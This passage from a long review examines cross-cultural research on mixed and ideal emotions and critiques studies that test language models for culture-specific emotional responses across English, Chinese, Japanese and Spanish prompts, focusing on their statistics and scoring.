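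Sims and colleagues call this kind of weak relationship a mixed experience. As with the invented ratings of Ana, Ben and Cleo, the measure can't show whether anyone felt much of both at once.

Ideal affect statistically accounted for part of the cultural difference. When the analysis included it, the gap in slope shrank from 0.46 to 0.32 between the two groups of adults, and from 0.36 to 0.09 between European American and Beijing students. However, ideal affect can't explain why Hong Kong students had more mixed experience than Beijing students, since the two groups' ideals did not differ significantly. People also rated their actual and ideal feelings together, in the same words, so one set of answers may have influenced the other.

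Chinese Americans in the adult study could answer in English or Chinese, and a footnote compares the two groups. The 27 of 68 who chose Chinese had an average ideal score of 1.31, similar to that of students in Hong Kong and Beijing, while those who answered in English averaged 2.28. The difference may reflect a change of norms with language, but people who prefer to answer in Chinese probably also differ in other ways, such as how long they have lived in the United States. Testers can avoid this problem with a model by asking it the same question in both languages.

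### A rival to dialectical thinking

Sims and colleagues tested whether wanting a balance of feelings is the same thing as dialectical thinking. They gave 99 students at Stanford and 95 in Hong Kong a questionnaire on ideal affect and another on dialectical views of the self, with items such as "I sometimes believe two things that contradict each other". The Hong Kong students scored as more dialectical and wanted a smaller gap between pleasant and unpleasant feelings. But within each group the two scores were almost unrelated, with correlations of .08 and .12. A broader measure of dialectical thinking might still have shown a connection.

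To test whether ideal affect causes mixed experience, the experimenters tried to change students' ideal affect. They attached electrodes to the fingers of fifty American and fifty Hong Kong students and said they would record responses to emotional pictures. They told half the students to focus only on good feelings and ignore bad ones, and the other half to do the opposite. Each student then wrote about a time when doing this had been valuable. Next, the experimenters pretended that the equipment had failed and moved on to a supposedly separate study, in which students watched auditions from the television contest *The X Factor* and repeatedly rated how positive and how negative they felt.

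The instructions changed what students wanted to feel. The gap they wanted between pleasant and unpleasant feelings was 2.72 in the "focus on the good" group and 2.22 in the other, while dialectical views did not change. During a pleasant clip, in which both contestants sang well, the slope between negative and positive feeling was −0.79 in the first group and −0.59 in the second. So students led to care less about maximising the good had more mixed feelings during this clip. The instructions made no significant difference during an unpleasant clip or a clip in which one contestant did well and another did badly.

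This is the best evidence that ideals affect mixed feelings, but some students may just have kept following the instructions. The instructions were about attention as well as desire, and the students' written answers stayed in view as a reminder while they watched.

The cultural differences also did not appear where ideal affect would predict them. Changing people's ideals had an effect only during the pleasant clip, when Americans and Hong Kong students did not differ. The Hong Kong students had more mixed feelings than the Americans during the other two clips. Miyamoto, Leu and their colleagues found the opposite pattern, with cultural differences only in pleasant situations. Sims and colleagues accept that something other than ideal affect or a dialectical view of the self must explain the differences in their unpleasant and combined clips.

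Ideal affect may still help explain why the evidence on interdependence is inconsistent. In both experience-sampling studies, people who valued independence over interdependence wanted a larger gap between good and bad feelings, but these values did not directly predict how mixed their actual feelings were. Interdependence might therefore affect mixed feelings indirectly, by changing what people want to feel.

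The explanation matters for an assistant because people who want to feel only good and people who accept some bad feeling need different replies. In a small follow-up, 28 Americans and 23 Hong Kong students rated how they wanted to feel while watching the same clips. The Americans wanted more positive than negative feeling during every clip, but the Hong Kong students wanted more negative than positive feeling during the unpleasant one. An assistant that correctly recognised sadness in a user who accepted it could still go wrong by trying to cheer them up.

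### What American and Chinese posts look like

Language models learn from text, not questionnaires, so these differences can affect a model only if they appear in people's writing. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (Cho, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared posts on Twitter in the United States with posts on Weibo, a similar Chinese service. The study matched 2,191 users on each platform by age and gender, and used 2.4 million English posts and 177,042 Chinese ones.

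They scored each post using a list of more than 20,000 words rated for valence and arousal. A post's scores were the average ratings of its words, counting repeated words each time they appeared. They then estimated how arousal changed as posts became more pleasant or more unpleasant.

On both platforms, strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant posts had higher arousal than neutral ones, and the increase was steeper in the American posts. For each unit of unpleasantness, arousal rose by 0.573 on Twitter and 0.404 on Weibo. For each unit of pleasantness, it rose by 0.181 on Twitter and 0.086 on Weibo, about twice as much in the American posts. However, the model explained only 14 per cent of the variation in arousal on Twitter and 8 per cent on Weibo.

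Pleasant, high-arousal posts also differed in topic: on Twitter they were often about birthdays, weekends and winning things, while on Weibo they were more often about affection, festivals and celebrities. Cho and colleagues suggest that Chinese users may feel free to be excited about a singer but not about their own success. If so, the norm depends on whose good news it is, and a model that toned down all its Chinese replies would not have learned it.

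The comparison is seriously flawed for this purpose because the Chinese word list is a translation that keeps the English ratings. The method therefore can't detect whether Chinese readers find the word for "quiet" more pleasant than Americans find "quiet". Weibo posts were also longer, at about 57 words against 16, and averaging over more words tends to pull scores towards the middle. Censorship may also have removed some expressions of strong feeling. The study is therefore better evidence of a difference between the two bodies of text than of one between the two populations.

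However, a difference in the text a model learns from may be enough to affect how it responds. Dave notes that American popular media also contain more excited, open-mouthed smiles than Chinese media, and Tsai and colleagues say that excitement still pervades American media even though European Americans now report valuing calm more. A model trained largely on English text could therefore learn to respond to good news with more excitement than many Americans say they want.

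## Language models given a survey about mixed feelings

A model that has learned to greet good news with excitement may still recognise that a promotion can make someone uneasy. Only one study appears to have tested whether models do this more in Japanese than in English. In *Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey*, Dudy and colleagues (2024) adapted a survey that Miyamoto and colleagues had used with Japanese and American respondents, and gave it in both languages to five language models: Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 7B, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models have replaced all five since the paper appeared in August 2024, so its results don't describe current models, but its method still matters because nobody seems to have published a better one.

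### Seven comparisons and one score

The models read ten situations of success or failure and rated the feelings involved. They also rated things other than pleasure and displeasure, such as motivation to change and a sense of responsibility for others. The prompts named no nationality, so the language was the only hint of a culture.

A model can give a different rating each time, so Dudy and colleagues ran the survey 80 times in each language. To choose this number, they compared pairs of batches from the same model using a t-test, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the answers. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and they wanted it to be typically above 0.5. But two batches from an unchanged model have no real difference, so their p-values should centre on about 0.5 whatever the batch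 size. The rule is therefore little help in judging whether 80 runs are enough.

Dudy and colleagues took seven comparisons between Japanese and Americans from the human study. For each comparison, they gave a model a plus if its Japanese and English answers differed significantly in the same direction as the two groups of people, a minus if they differed significantly in the opposite direction, and a blank otherwise. The model's score was its pluses minus its minuses, divided by seven. GPT-3.5 had four pluses and two minuses, so it scored 2/7, which the paper gives as 28.5 per cent. The other four models scored zero.

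Only one of the seven comparisons, labelled "Positive and negative", tests pleasant and unpleasant feelings together. No model got a plus on it. One got a minus, meaning that its answers were more mixed in English than in Japanese, and the other four, including Gemma and GPT-4, got blanks. GPT-3.5's four pluses, the best score in the study, all came from other comparisons, so they are no evidence that any model had learned the Japanese pattern of mixed feelings.

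The human result on this comparison is weak too. Dudy and colleagues list it at p < 0.1, short of the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true difference between Japanese and Americans is exactly the size observed, a repeat with the same number of people would reach significance at best half the time, and only 38 per cent of the time if the original p-value was close to 0.1. New groups of Japanese and American respondents could easily have produced a blank too, so seven out of seven is not a realistic standard for a model.

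### What zero means

Because pluses and minuses cancel, a model with seven blanks and a model with three pluses and three minuses both score zero. The first might be applying one norm in both languages. The second changes its answers with the language, but not in the way people do, which fits the hypothesis that its manner belongs to no culture. Reporting the numbers of pluses, minuses and blanks separately would distinguish these cases.

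GPT-3.5's score could be due to chance. Its answers differed significantly between languages on six of the seven comparisons. If each difference had been equally likely to go either way, at least four of the six would have matched the human direction about 34 per cent of the time (22 of 64 possible outcomes). This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which they are not, because they come from the same survey. Still, with five models in the study, one score this good would be unsurprising even if no model had learned anything about Japanese emotional norms.

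A plus also doesn't show that a difference is large. With 80 answers on each side, a t-test counts a difference as significant once it exceeds about 0.31 standard deviations. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is nearly half a point. But Hu and colleagues found that models' emotional answers can be almost identical from run to run. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a difference of about 0.06 points, too small for a user to notice, would be significant.

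The 80 runs also repeat the same ten situations, so they give a precise estimate of how a model answers those ten but hardly any information about how it would answer others. Researchers need more situations, rather than more runs, to learn that.

### Language against stated nationality

In the second study, Dudy and colleagues varied the prompt language and the cultural persona separately. They asked the models to rate each situation as a Japanese or an American participant, and gave each instruction in both languages. They ran the seven comparisons on pairs of surveys and counted a comparison as similar when the t-test found no significant difference. The table gives the number of similar comparisons out of seven.

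| Surveys compared | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Japanese participant, both in English | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| American and Japanese participant, both in Japanese | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| American participant, in English and in Japanese | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japanese participant, in English and in Japanese | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answers were similar in 39 of the 70 comparisons when only the nationality changed, but in just 5 when only the language changed, and all 5 were from Mistral. Dudy and colleagues concluded that language affected the answers more than the participant's stated origin did.

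That conclusion fits GPT-4, the most capable of the five models, least well. Naming a different nationality changed its answers on all seven comparisons in English and on five of seven in Japanese, so it responded strongly to both cues. But these counts don't show whether GPT-4's answers as a "Japanese participant" moved closer to those of real Japanese respondents. They could have moved towards a stereotype instead. *From Anger to Joy* (2025), a later study, reports that Gemma, Llama and Mistral models attributed different emotions to people depending on the nationality in the prompt, with more shame for countries in Asia and the Pacific and more fear and joy for African ones. Such broad regional patterns look more like stereotypes than local norms.

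Dudy and colleagues had also expected each model's answers under a stated nationality to resemble its answers from the first study in the same language, but they found no such resemblance in any model. Even when asked in English to answer as an "American participant", the models did not answer as they did in English by default. This might count against the hypothesis of one Anglophone norm, since a model that applied American norms by default should have changed little when told to be American. However, the request to answer as a participant could have changed the ratings by itself. A control prompt that asked for "a participant" and named no country would have shown whether it did.

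A non-significant t-test shows only that the test did not detect a difference, which does not establish that the answers are similar. Dudy and colleagues also counted a pair of surveys as similar when as few as two of the seven comparisons were non-significant. For example, GPT-4's answers in Japanese as an American and as a Japanese person counted as similar, although they differed on the other five comparisons. By this method, Mistral showed half of the expected similarities and GPT-4 showed one in eight. But Mistral's answers as an American in English and as a Japanese person in Japanese, which should differ most, also had three non-significant comparisons. Dudy and colleagues took Mistral's high count of similarities as a sign of low sensitivity to culture.

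To show that a model has no cultural pattern, researchers must decide in advance how small a difference counts as none, then show that the data rule out anything larger. Suppose that Japanese people score half a point higher than Americans on MIN, the smaller of a person's pleasant and unpleasant ratings. A model's Japanese answers score 0.1 higher than its English ones, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.3. The interval excludes half a point, so the model does not shift as much as people do. If the interval ran from −0.4 to 0.6 instead, the model might not shift at all, or it might shift as much as people do. An ordinary t-test is non-significant in both cases, and the scoring in the first study would record both as a blank.

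### Eight languages

For the third study, Dudy and colleagues added versions of the survey in six languages, with no stated nationality. They grouped Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese with Japanese as East Asian, and French, German and Spanish with English as European, and expected answers to be similar within each group. Each group has six pairs of languages, which gives 30 comparisons across the five models. Answers were similar in 10 of the 30 East Asian comparisons and 5 of the 30 European ones.

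Dudy and colleagues give two possible reasons. The models may have picked up something that East Asian cultures share, or they may have seen too little text in East Asian languages to tell the cultures apart, while the larger amount of European text let them make finer distinctions.

Both explanations may be unnecessary, because the gap comes entirely from English, which resembled no other language in any model. Without English, the European group has three pairs per model, and 5 of those 15 pairs were similar, the same one-third rate as in the East Asian group. Dudy and colleagues suggest that English answers differ because English makes up 55 per cent of the web and mostly reflects American culture. The result makes it hard to believe that these models composed one English answer and translated it into the other seven languages, though differences in how translators worded the questions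 could also have made the English answers differ.

More similarity within East Asia would not have shown that the models follow each culture's norms, since Japanese and South Koreans, for example, differ widely in how much they value excitement. The summary also counts only pairs within a group, so it does not show whether the similarity is related to region. Korean answers might resemble German ones as often as they resemble Japanese ones.

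### Situations that gave the answer away

Dudy and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write their situations, whereas Miyamoto and colleagues had taken theirs from respondents. The examples of typical successes and failures therefore came from an American company's model, and two other models from the same company then answered questions about them.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) first asked GPT-4 to write the scenarios for *EmoBench*, a set of questions about emotional understanding in English and Chinese. The drafts named the emotions and their causes outright, so a model could answer the questions with little reasoning. The researchers kept the drafts as inspiration and wrote the scenarios by hand.

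The mixed-emotion survey has the same weakness, and it does the most harm here because the situation descriptions include the fact that the person has mixed feelings. People from different cultures differ in whether they see something bad in a good event, but a model that has been told the feelings are mixed can rate both positive and negative feelings highly in any language. Dudy and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results, but note that the wording was the same throughout and that the models still showed no consistent pattern. Uniform wording doesn't remove the problem, because if it raises mixed feelings to a similar level in both languages, it can erase the difference that the survey is meant to find. In that case, one would expect the four blanks in the "Positive and negative" comparison.

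### Near misses since 2024

No one appears to have repeated the survey on a model from 2025 or 2026, or to have otherwise measured whether models' mixed emotions differ between languages as people's do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite the survey in their April 2026 paper, but they studied other emotions and left Japan to future work. In July 2026, Gao, Shimizu and colleagues tested five models on Japanese workplace culture, the setting of the promotion example, and asked Japanese crowd workers to rate the output. But they analysed emotions by valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person feels), so they did not measure pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately.

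Benchmarks of emotion in text resemble a survey about mixed feelings in other ways. *BRIGHTER* (2025) covers 28 languages and allows several emotions per text, but its labels describe what a text conveys, whereas a survey of norms asks what an event should make someone feel. *CULEMO* (2025) asks models about situations but accepts only one emotion word per answer. It also describes an earlier evaluation of ChatGPT in Hausa, with up to 37 questions, that allowed "mixed" as an answer. That label would identify a mixture of feelings but not the strength of each.

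In *EmoBench*'s category for complex emotions, GPT-4 chose both the right emotion and the right cause 72 per cent of the time in English and 67 per cent in Chinese. Each question in the benchmark has one correct answer, which translators carried over from one language to the other. A model would therefore lose marks for answering as Chinese people do where their answers differ from the key.

The most relevant newer evidence examines habits of thought that may underlie mixed feelings. Lu, Song and Zhang reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 that GPT and Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese than in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that each task in that study had only 4 to 12 items. They wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four experiments and gave them to eight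 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In one experiment, they asked the models how relationships would develop, because expecting change is part of dialectical thinking. Prompt language had no significant overall effect in any of the four experiments.

If language doesn't change how dialectical or interdependent a model's answers are, there is less reason to expect it to change how mixed its reported emotions are. But language did have a significant effect in seven of the 32 combinations of model and experiment, when chance alone would produce one or two. The effect was significant for GPT in two experiments and for Claude, Gemini and Grok in none. Sun and Wang reasonably conclude that the effects are too unstable to count as a cultural orientation, but they also rely on non-significant tests, and they did not ask about feelings.

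### The missing test

A better test would start with situations from people in Japan and the United States, written by native speakers of each language and checked in translation. Some would be mainly pleasant, some mainly unpleasant and some balanced, and none would mention mixed feelings. A few would be plainly good or plainly bad, to detect whether a model reports mixed feelings in every situation. Sun and Wang's range of 30 to 60 items is more sensible than ten.

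The questions would ask about pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately, because a single overall rating can hide mixed feelings. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, Öhman and Mohammad (2026) compared the emotion labels that people had given to tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish with separate ratings of how positive or negative each tweet was. Among tweets labelled with both positive and negative emotions, only 38 per cent were rated neutral or mixed overall. The rest were rated positive or negative, so the overall rating alone would not show that they also contained an opposite feeling.

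Showing a model the whole list of emotions in a survey could also lead it to report mixed feelings because of the format alone. *Enhancing Multi-Label Emotion Analysis and Corresponding Intensities for Ethiopian Languages* (2025) reports that models which choose from a list of emotions often pick several even when most texts carry only one, so the researchers asked about one emotion at a time.

The score should follow the same pattern as the human finding, with a difference in pleasant situations but not in unpleasant ones. Here are invented average MIN scores for three models.

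| Model | Pleasant, English | Pleasant, Japanese | Unpleasant, English | Unpleasant, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the human pattern | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Answers alike in both languages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gives more mixed answers to everything in Japanese | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A test that used only pleasant situations would give the first and third models the same result. Subtracting the shift in unpleasant situations from the shift in pleasant ones gives 0.6 for the first model and zero for the third. The subtraction also removes much of the effect of translation and of rating habits that differ between languages. The second model scores zero too, so researchers would need to report both shifts along with the difference.

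Finally, people in both countries should answer the same questions. The original human data date from 2010 or earlier, and Dudy and colleagues note that norms may have shifted since then. They plan to repeat the study with human participants. A comparison of English with Chinese could start from the data that Sims and colleagues collected in the United States, Beijing and Hong Kong, although those participants were rating moments in their own lives, which a model cannot do.

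## Language models tested on ideal feelings and on social emotions

Two studies from 2026 tested language models on questions where the human evidence is firmer than it is for mixed feelings. Hu and colleagues asked which feelings a person would ideally want to have, the subject of affect valuation theory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked which feelings a person would show to friends and family. Both teams concluded that the models match no human group, but some of the mismatch comes from which human data they used for comparison and how they scored the answers.

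### English prompts raised both excitement and calm

Hu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 the same tasks in English and Chinese, 100 times for each model in each language. In the ideal-affect task, the model had to imagine being a person and rate how often, in an ideal world, it would want to have each of 39 feelings in a typical week, with 5 as the highest rating. The prompt did not name a nationality.

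The 2006 research by Tsai and colleagues would predict more ideal excitement in English and more ideal calm in Chinese. Ideal excitement was higher with English prompts than with Chinese ones (4.52 vs. 4.12), but so was ideal calm (4.93 vs. 4.72). Hu and colleagues concluded that English makes the models more emotional in general rather than more American.

That conclusion depends on comparing the models with the 2006 results. The 2025 meta-analysis found that European Americans value both excitement and calm more than East Asians do, and the models moved in the same direction. But the meta-analysis standardised each person's answers, while Hu's averages appear to be raw ratings. A model that rated every pleasant feeling higher in English would produce the same result, even if it had learned nothing about Americans.

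Comparing the two feelings within each language removes part of this problem. Calm was rated above excitement by 0.60 points in Chinese and 0.41 in English, so it was relatively more valued in Chinese, as the 2006 research would predict. But the calm ratings were almost at the top of the scale. ERNIE in English rated ideal calm at 5.00 in all 100 runs, and since the two models together averaged 4.93, GPT-4o must have averaged about 4.86. The gap may be smaller in English only because the calm ratings could hardly go higher.

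People rarely give ratings this high. In the meta-analysis, they rated even ideal happiness and contentment at only 4.23. Hu and colleagues say people trade excitement off against calm, while the models' answers maximize both. The human evidence for that trade-off is weaker than they suggest, since Chinese Americans in the 2006 research valued excitement as much as European Americans did and valued calm more. A human group would be less likely to give a hundred identical answers than to value both feelings highly.

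The models also described their ideal state in their own words. English answers contained more words for excitement than Chinese ones (1.50 against 0.44) and more words for calm (2.83 against 1.90). These are counts per answer, so longer answers in English could explain both differences.

The developer's country did not predict the ratings either. ERNIE, the Chinese model, rated ideal excitement at 4.65, and GPT-4o rated it at 4.00.

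### Pictures and reasoning

The generated pictures came closer to the human pattern. Hu and colleagues had two image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0, show a person succeeding or failing at an important goal, and used two AI models to classify the emotion in each picture. For success, DALL-E 3 produced 113 pictures classified as excited and 2 as calm, while iRAG-1.0 produced 79 excited and 41 calm. Americans likewise show more excitement and less calm than East Asians when they draw their own successes. The language of the prompt also affected the success pictures, but in the opposite direction from the human difference.

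Hu and colleagues see the contrast between pictures and ratings as a sign that the models' cultural tendencies are incoherent. However, the pictures and the ratings came from different systems, which may have been trained on different material. AI judges classified the pictures, and no person checked their classifications.

Four other tasks tested holistic thinking, the habit of attending to context and relationships. In one, the models saw three words, such as "seagull", "sky" and "dog", and chose the two that go together best. East Asians are more likely than Americans to pair the seagull with the sky, and a higher score means more pairings of this kind. The average score was 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, so Hu and colleagues concluded that language had no effect.

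Averaging the two models' scores hid a large effect of language on each, in opposite directions. ERNIE scored 6.78 in English and 5.30 in Chinese, so, given the combined averages, GPT-4o must have scored about 7.30 in English and 8.90 in Chinese. Only GPT-4o shifted in the direction people would. In another task, about a team member who kept arriving late, the models blamed the individual less and the group more when prompted in Chinese, as people would, but the differences were only 0.06 and 0.12 points on a seven-point scale.

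### Interdependence in Chinese

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) had reported clearer switching, with both GPT and ERNIE giving more interdependent and holistic responses in Chinese. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose diagrams of overlapping circles to represent closeness to family or colleagues, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*.

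Lu and colleagues also tested advice by asking GPT to help an insurance company choose between a slogan about "your future" and one about "your family's future". GPT leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English. If the same tendency extends to emotions, an assistant might be more likely to mention the colleague's bad day to a promoted worker who writes in Chinese. But none of the measures that MIT Sloan describes covers feelings.

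The main evidence against this comes from Sun and Wang, who found no consistent effect of language in newer models. Their experiment on whether people blame personality or circumstances is a weaker challenge than the others, because they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that asking a model in English to act as a Chinese person moves its answers towards the Chinese pattern, so the instruction could have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. Sun and Wang also made the models give a reason for each rating, which the original study had not done, and had to write their own items because Lu's team had not released theirs.

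GPT's choices in the word task support Lu's result, but ERNIE's contradict it. These results don't settle whether a model's ideal feelings change with the language, because Sims and colleagues found dialectical thinking and ideal feelings almost unrelated among people of the same culture.

### Is post-training the cause?

Hu and colleagues think post-training hides cultural differences by giving models the manner of a uniformly positive assistant. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same questionnaire in both languages before and after post-training. If the explanation is right, the model should show cultural differences before post-training that are missing afterward. Hu and colleagues tested only finished models, and they acknowledge that their account of how models converge is a theoretical inference.

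Language models can have a positive tilt even without post-training. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. People in a similar experiment rated gains and losses about equally strongly. Eight of nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than losses, and so did Llama 3.1 405B, a base model trained on text without post-training. It rated a £5 gain at about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32. One possible reason is that people use positive words more often than negative ones in all kinds of writing and in many languages.

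The evidence from the base model is preliminary. The provider withdrew the model before the main experiment, so the results come from an earlier dataset with slightly different prompts. Llama 3.1 70B, the closest post-trained relative in the study, was the only model without a clear tilt towards gains. If post-training had added the tilt, one would expect the opposite. But the two models differ in size as well as training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of post-training. The experiment was also about money rather than culture. It shows that a model's positivity is not enough to identify post-training as the cause, though post-training may still add to it.

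Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *REGARD*, offer evidence on the role of the developer's country. They asked 19 models, in Russian, for their opinions of 500 people, places, events and groups from 12 post-Soviet countries. Two other AI models scored the answers from 0 to 1 for valence and arousal. Average valence ranged from 0.61 to 0.76, so every model's answers were pleasant on average. Average arousal varied more, from 0.34 to 0.58.

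The Russian models differed from one another. YandexGPT had the lowest arousal of all the models, but GigaChat and T-pro were in the most intense group, along with China's GLM-4.7 and Google's Gemma. When asked about the 1988 earthquake in Spitak, Armenia, YandexGPT wrote about the importance of earthquake safety and the lessons of the past, while Gemma wrote of immeasurable suffering and a wound that had not healed.

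Much of the variation in arousal was associated with evasiveness. The judges marked 55 per cent of YandexGPT's answers as generic, compared with 1 per cent of GLM's, and models that gave more generic answers tended to score lower on arousal (a correlation of −.81 across the 19 models). Some of the difference in arousal remained when Chetvergov and colleagues excluded the generic answers.

They attribute the differences to instruction tuning, a part of post-training, and argue that Qwen2.5 models appear in all three of their groups. But the Qwen2.5 models fall into only two groups, and the Qwen model in the most intense group is Qwen3.6, from a later generation. Like Hu and colleagues, they did not compare any model before and after training. The two judges often disagreed about the arousal of a single answer (r = .46), though they ranked the models almost identically (.93).

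The study cannot show whether any model follows Russian norms, because it had no English prompts and no answers from Russian speakers. Its results do complicate the idea that all assistants share one manner, since the models were all mildly positive but differed in intensity.

### Pride, anger and friendliness

Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a survey from *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* (Salvador, Idrovo Carlier and colleagues, 2024). In the part they compared with models, 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans considered four situations: doing well in an exam, doing badly in one, and learning that something good or bad had happened to friends or family. For each situation, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express a range of emotions when talking about it with friends and family. The questions were about what people would show, which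 can differ from what they feel or want to feel.

In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' summary, Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, more strongly than disengaging ones, such as pride and anger, and European Americans did the reverse.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the survey to DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 32B and a small OpenAI model. They first call the OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini but later describe it as a reasoning model, which suggests it was o4-mini. Each model answered as a white American in English, and as a Mexican and a Chilean in Spanish. The researchers asked about one emotion in one situation per prompt and ran each prompt 190 times.

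All six models portrayed European Americans as expressing engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, the opposite of the human result. Both human groups expressed closeness and friendliness more than pride and self-esteem, but European Americans expressed anger and frustration much more than guilt and shame. Their overall preference for disengaging emotions must therefore come from the unpleasant ones. The models exaggerated European Americans' friendliness and distinguished less between their anger and guilt.

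Doing well in an exam is the situation closest to the office worker's promotion. People in all three countries leaned towards pride and self-esteem in this situation, European Americans most of all. Most models did too, but more so when answering as Mexicans or Chileans than as Americans. When answering as Americans, Gemini and Qwen put closeness and friendliness first.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward this sociable manner, but they did not test the idea.

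The paper also classifies emotions inconsistently. Its table lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, while its text and appendix classify them the other way round, as Kitayama and colleagues do. Most likely, someone swapped two column headings, since the discussion of results treats guilt as engaging and the reanalysis of the human data reproduced the original findings. If the error also affected the analysis of the models, the results for unpleasant emotions and for the overall comparison would be wrong. The results for pleasant emotions would be unaffected, and they also differ from the human pattern. Among people, the gap between friendliness and pride was larger for Latin Americans, but in five of the six models it was larger for European Americans.

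A second human study shows why "interdependent" is too broad a category for testing a model. The study had about 550 participants from Colombia, the United States and Japan, according to The University Record, a University of Michigan publication. The Japanese participants expressed positive emotions less than the other two groups did, and expressed guilt and shame more. A model that learned one style of emotional expression for all interdependent cultures would be wrong about either Colombia or Japan.

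### What the scores show about Spanish and English

Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave each model a point for every human finding it reproduced, subtracted a point for every finding it reversed, and gave zero when there was no significant difference. The paper refers to nine findings but lists eight. Two models' totals also don't match their individual entries. Phi's entries add up to 0, but its reported total is 2, and Qwen's add up to 3, but its reported total is 4.

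The next table uses the corrected totals. "Spanish" and "English" refer to the language of the prompts for the Mexican and Chilean personas, since the American persona always had English prompts. The last two columns count only the three findings that compare the groups by degree, such as which is more expressive overall.

| Model | All eight, Spanish | All eight, English | Three group comparisons, Spanish | Three group comparisons, English |
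|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini | 2 | 6 | −1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Phi | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Mistral | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

A model that ignored culture altogether could score 3. If it always rated engaging emotions above disengaging ones, whichever group it was asked to portray, it would gain a point for Latin Americans and lose one for European Americans. It could gain three more points for patterns that both human groups share, such as expressing positive emotions more than negative ones. No model scored above 3 with Spanish prompts.

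All six scores improved when the Mexican and Chilean personas were prompted in English, and the OpenAI model and Gemini then got all three group comparisons right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues infer that the models' knowledge of Latin Americans is more accessible in English than in Spanish.

The results could have a simpler explanation, because the American persona in the original test answered in English and the others in Spanish. Any general effect of language would therefore look like a cultural difference. Hu and colleagues found that English prompts raised ratings of pleasant feelings compared with Chinese ones. If English has a similar effect compared with Spanish, it would make Americans seem too expressive, and using English for every persona would correct this even if the model showed no better knowledge of Mexico or Chile. The Spanish prompt also switches between the formal and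 informal words for "you", which could affect the answers. Testing the American persona in Spanish would help separate these explanations.

The smallest improvements may be due to chance. Mistral and Qwen each gained one point from the switch to English, but repeating the survey can apparently change a score by that much. The OpenAI model accepted only one setting for temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, so the paper's "higher temperature" test only repeated the main test for that model, yet its score was one point lower.

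The model's main error about European Americans could not improve in this test because the prompts for that group were already in English. Every prompt also named a nationality, so the results give little evidence of how the model would respond to a Mexican user who writes in Spanish without mentioning one.

### Too little variety

People in the same country disagree about how strongly they would show an emotion, but a model gives much the same answer each time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of categories, calculated from the share p of answers at each point on the scale:

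N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

N is 6 if answers are spread evenly over all six points, 2 if they are split evenly between two points, and about 1.2 if 95 per cent are at one point and 5 per cent at another. The average N for humans was 4.94 for the United States and 5.26 for both Mexico and Chile. For the models it was 2.79 for the United States, 3.30 for Mexico and 3.23 for Chile, so their answers varied least when they answered as Americans.

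An average can hide differences within a group. Suppose half of a group would express guilt at 2 and the other half at 6. A model that always answers 4 matches the group's average but none of its members. Its answers could pass a test of national averages and still poorly predict how any one user would react.

Low variety in the answers also distorts significance tests. The original human study used analysis of variance, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. As the variation within groups approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, so even a trivial difference between groups looks highly significant. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore switched to the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the answers.

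The new test avoids the collapse, but tiny differences can still be statistically significant. If a model rated friendliness at 5 in all 190 runs as an American, and as a Mexican answered 5 in 184 runs and 4 in six, the averages would differ by only 0.03 points, yet the Mann–Whitney test would give a p-value of about 0.01. The paper's scoring would treat this the same as a difference of two points. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report the distance between the distributions, which is more informative.

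Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, made Qwen's answers far more varied when it responded as an American. Its effective number of categories rose by 3.4, but its score for matching the human findings fell by three points.

The models' ratings were also closer to one another than to people's, with an average correlation of .72 between two models and .47 between a model and people. Bhattacharyya and colleagues saw no meaningful difference by the developer's country. This is some of the better evidence that models share a manner that no human group has, although REGARD suggests that they don't all express it with the same intensity.

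### One question at a time, or all together

Some of that shared manner may come from how researchers ask questions. People who fill in a questionnaire can usually see or remember the other items, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues had the models rate each emotion in a separate prompt.

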